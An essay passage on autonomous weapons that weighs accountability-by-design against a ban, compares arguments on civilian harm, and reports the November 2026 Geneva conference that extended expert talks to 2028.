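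Perfect records would strengthen the legitimacy argument, because a government could cite its spotless procedures to defend its weapons. In its introduction to an interview with Schwarz, the Carnegie Council says technology executives present military AI as essential to preserving democracy. It warns that this "virtuous" message is creating an industry that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve weapons. Better records would not weaken the incentive for conflict that this reliance creates.

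Whether respectable safeguards lead to more harm depends on how armies use the weapons. Human Rights Watch points to cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Their supporters used to say that an army could lawfully use them against a lone target in an empty desert, but armies used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. By contrast, since the 1980s warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down missiles, and navies have mostly kept them for that purpose. But a cheap drone can fly into a town, which a gun fixed to a ship can't do, so cluster munitions are probably the better comparison for the drone.

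The displacement argument would still be partly right. Voters could learn from complete records how many people died and what the army gained, which they need to know to judge a war. But the records can't make anyone consider whether the war was worth fighting. That depends on legislators and voters, who can do so however well or badly the weapons are designed.

### Whether autonomous weapons would save civilians

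Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a ban could lead to more deaths. Human Rights Watch quotes opponents of a ban who think it would be a mistake to sacrifice "reduced battlefield harm" for the principle that a human must always be accountable. The objection is serious if these weapons would kill fewer civilians.

Most of the evidence concerns human weaknesses. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait to be sure of a target, and that it won't attack out of anger. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and reasons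 calmly. American forces in Afghanistan often misidentified their targets, which supports his argument to some extent.

This evidence shows that a better decision-maker could save many civilians, but not that a machine would decide better than a person. To find out, an army would have to compare similar attacks by people and by autonomous weapons, and none seems to have published such a comparison. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are a single case, so they are weak evidence of how often such weapons fail.

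More attacks could also outweigh better accuracy, as Crootof fears. If people kill five civilians in 100 attacks, and a machine kills two per 100 but makes 300 attacks, civilian deaths rise from five to six. The defenders therefore have to show that the number of attacks wouldn't rise faster than accuracy improves.

Human Rights Watch doubted in 2016 that machines would ever reliably judge human intentions, such as whether a soldier is surrendering, and said it was "not credible" to assume that anyone would solve the problem. Predictions about what AI will never do have often been wrong, so a ban based on this one could lose its justification. The dignity argument would not depend on such a prediction.

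### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to start negotiating a ban in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts had prepared for the conference under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft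 elements.

The elements seem weak on accountability. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a report by the German technology site heise online, says that they lack central provisions on traceability, predictability and reliability. They also leave out AI used to select targets, such as the Israeli army used in Gaza. If this is right, a treaty that merely copied the elements would not require the records that accountability-by-design depends on, and would not cover a system like Lavender.

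The convention's members had already agreed in 2019 on the general principles that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. The principles are not binding, and they don't specify what an army must record or who may read it.

At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty, and the Guardian reported over 100. A News reported that in October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations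 on an instrument.

*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules and that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The United States wanted the next stage of talks to last five years, according to Head Topics. Germany said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting a different mandate. It favours banning weapons that are entirely beyond human control and regulating others with autonomous functions.

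The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The states therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, in the Associated Press's wording in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The experts have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to work on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and on other possible measures. In 2028 they are due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be binding.

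Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not started negotiations at once. Nakamitsu is right that a treaty is still possible, but the states have also kept the rule that lets any opponent block it in 2028. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. That might produce a treaty sooner, but the states with the most advanced weapons could refuse to join.

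### Rules in the meantime

Supporters of accountability-by-design have three replies to the claim that they are asking the wrong question. The first is that governments can decide both which weapons to ban and how the rest should be designed. A treaty could ban autonomous weapons that target people and require limits, testing and logs for those it permits. The Red Cross and the large campaign groups now want some version of this. This reply does not fully satisfy someone who thinks any death caused by a machine's choice violates dignity, since a permitted weapon that attacks a truck could still kill its driver.

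Another response is that armies already use these systems and a treaty is years away at best. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a total ban was unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong. He favours specific measures such as "circuit breakers". A war in 2027 would come before the experts' recommendation in 2028, and a fourteen-day limit on images would benefit families in the war zone even if it did not settle whether such weapons are acceptable.

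Finally, a ban would also need records. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on a software setting that an inspector can't see from outside. Under Gubrud and Altmann's proposed scheme, a treaty organisation could check whether a human command had preceded a suspicious attack. To enforce a ban on targeting people, inspectors might also read the list of objects a weapon's developers had trained it to attack, as Ukrainian investigators did with Russian drones. But an army could add people to the list in an update after an inspection, so inspectors would need a reliable record of updates too.

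Critics answer that interim measures can become permanent. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting* (2024), Mary Wareham said that the time for codes of conduct and other voluntary measures had passed, and that incremental steps were "no substitute for explicit new international rules". The Pentagon has left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined since 2012, which gives this fear some support.

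The history of landmines supports both sides. In 1996 the members of the conventional weapons convention agreed that anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, and that many of them had to destroy themselves or stop working after a set time. These design requirements did not prevent a ban. Frustrated governments negotiated one outside the convention the following year, and most of the world's states later joined. But the United States stayed out and used the safety features to justify keeping some mines. Under a policy announced in 2004, it gave up long-lasting mines but kept those that destroyed themselves, arguing that they posed little danger to civilians.

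A government could give interim rules an expiry date, but it would have to decide what happens if there is no treaty by then. Armies would oppose the rules from the start if the weapons became illegal on that date. If the rules lapsed instead, the army in the invented case could go back to using nine-week-old images.
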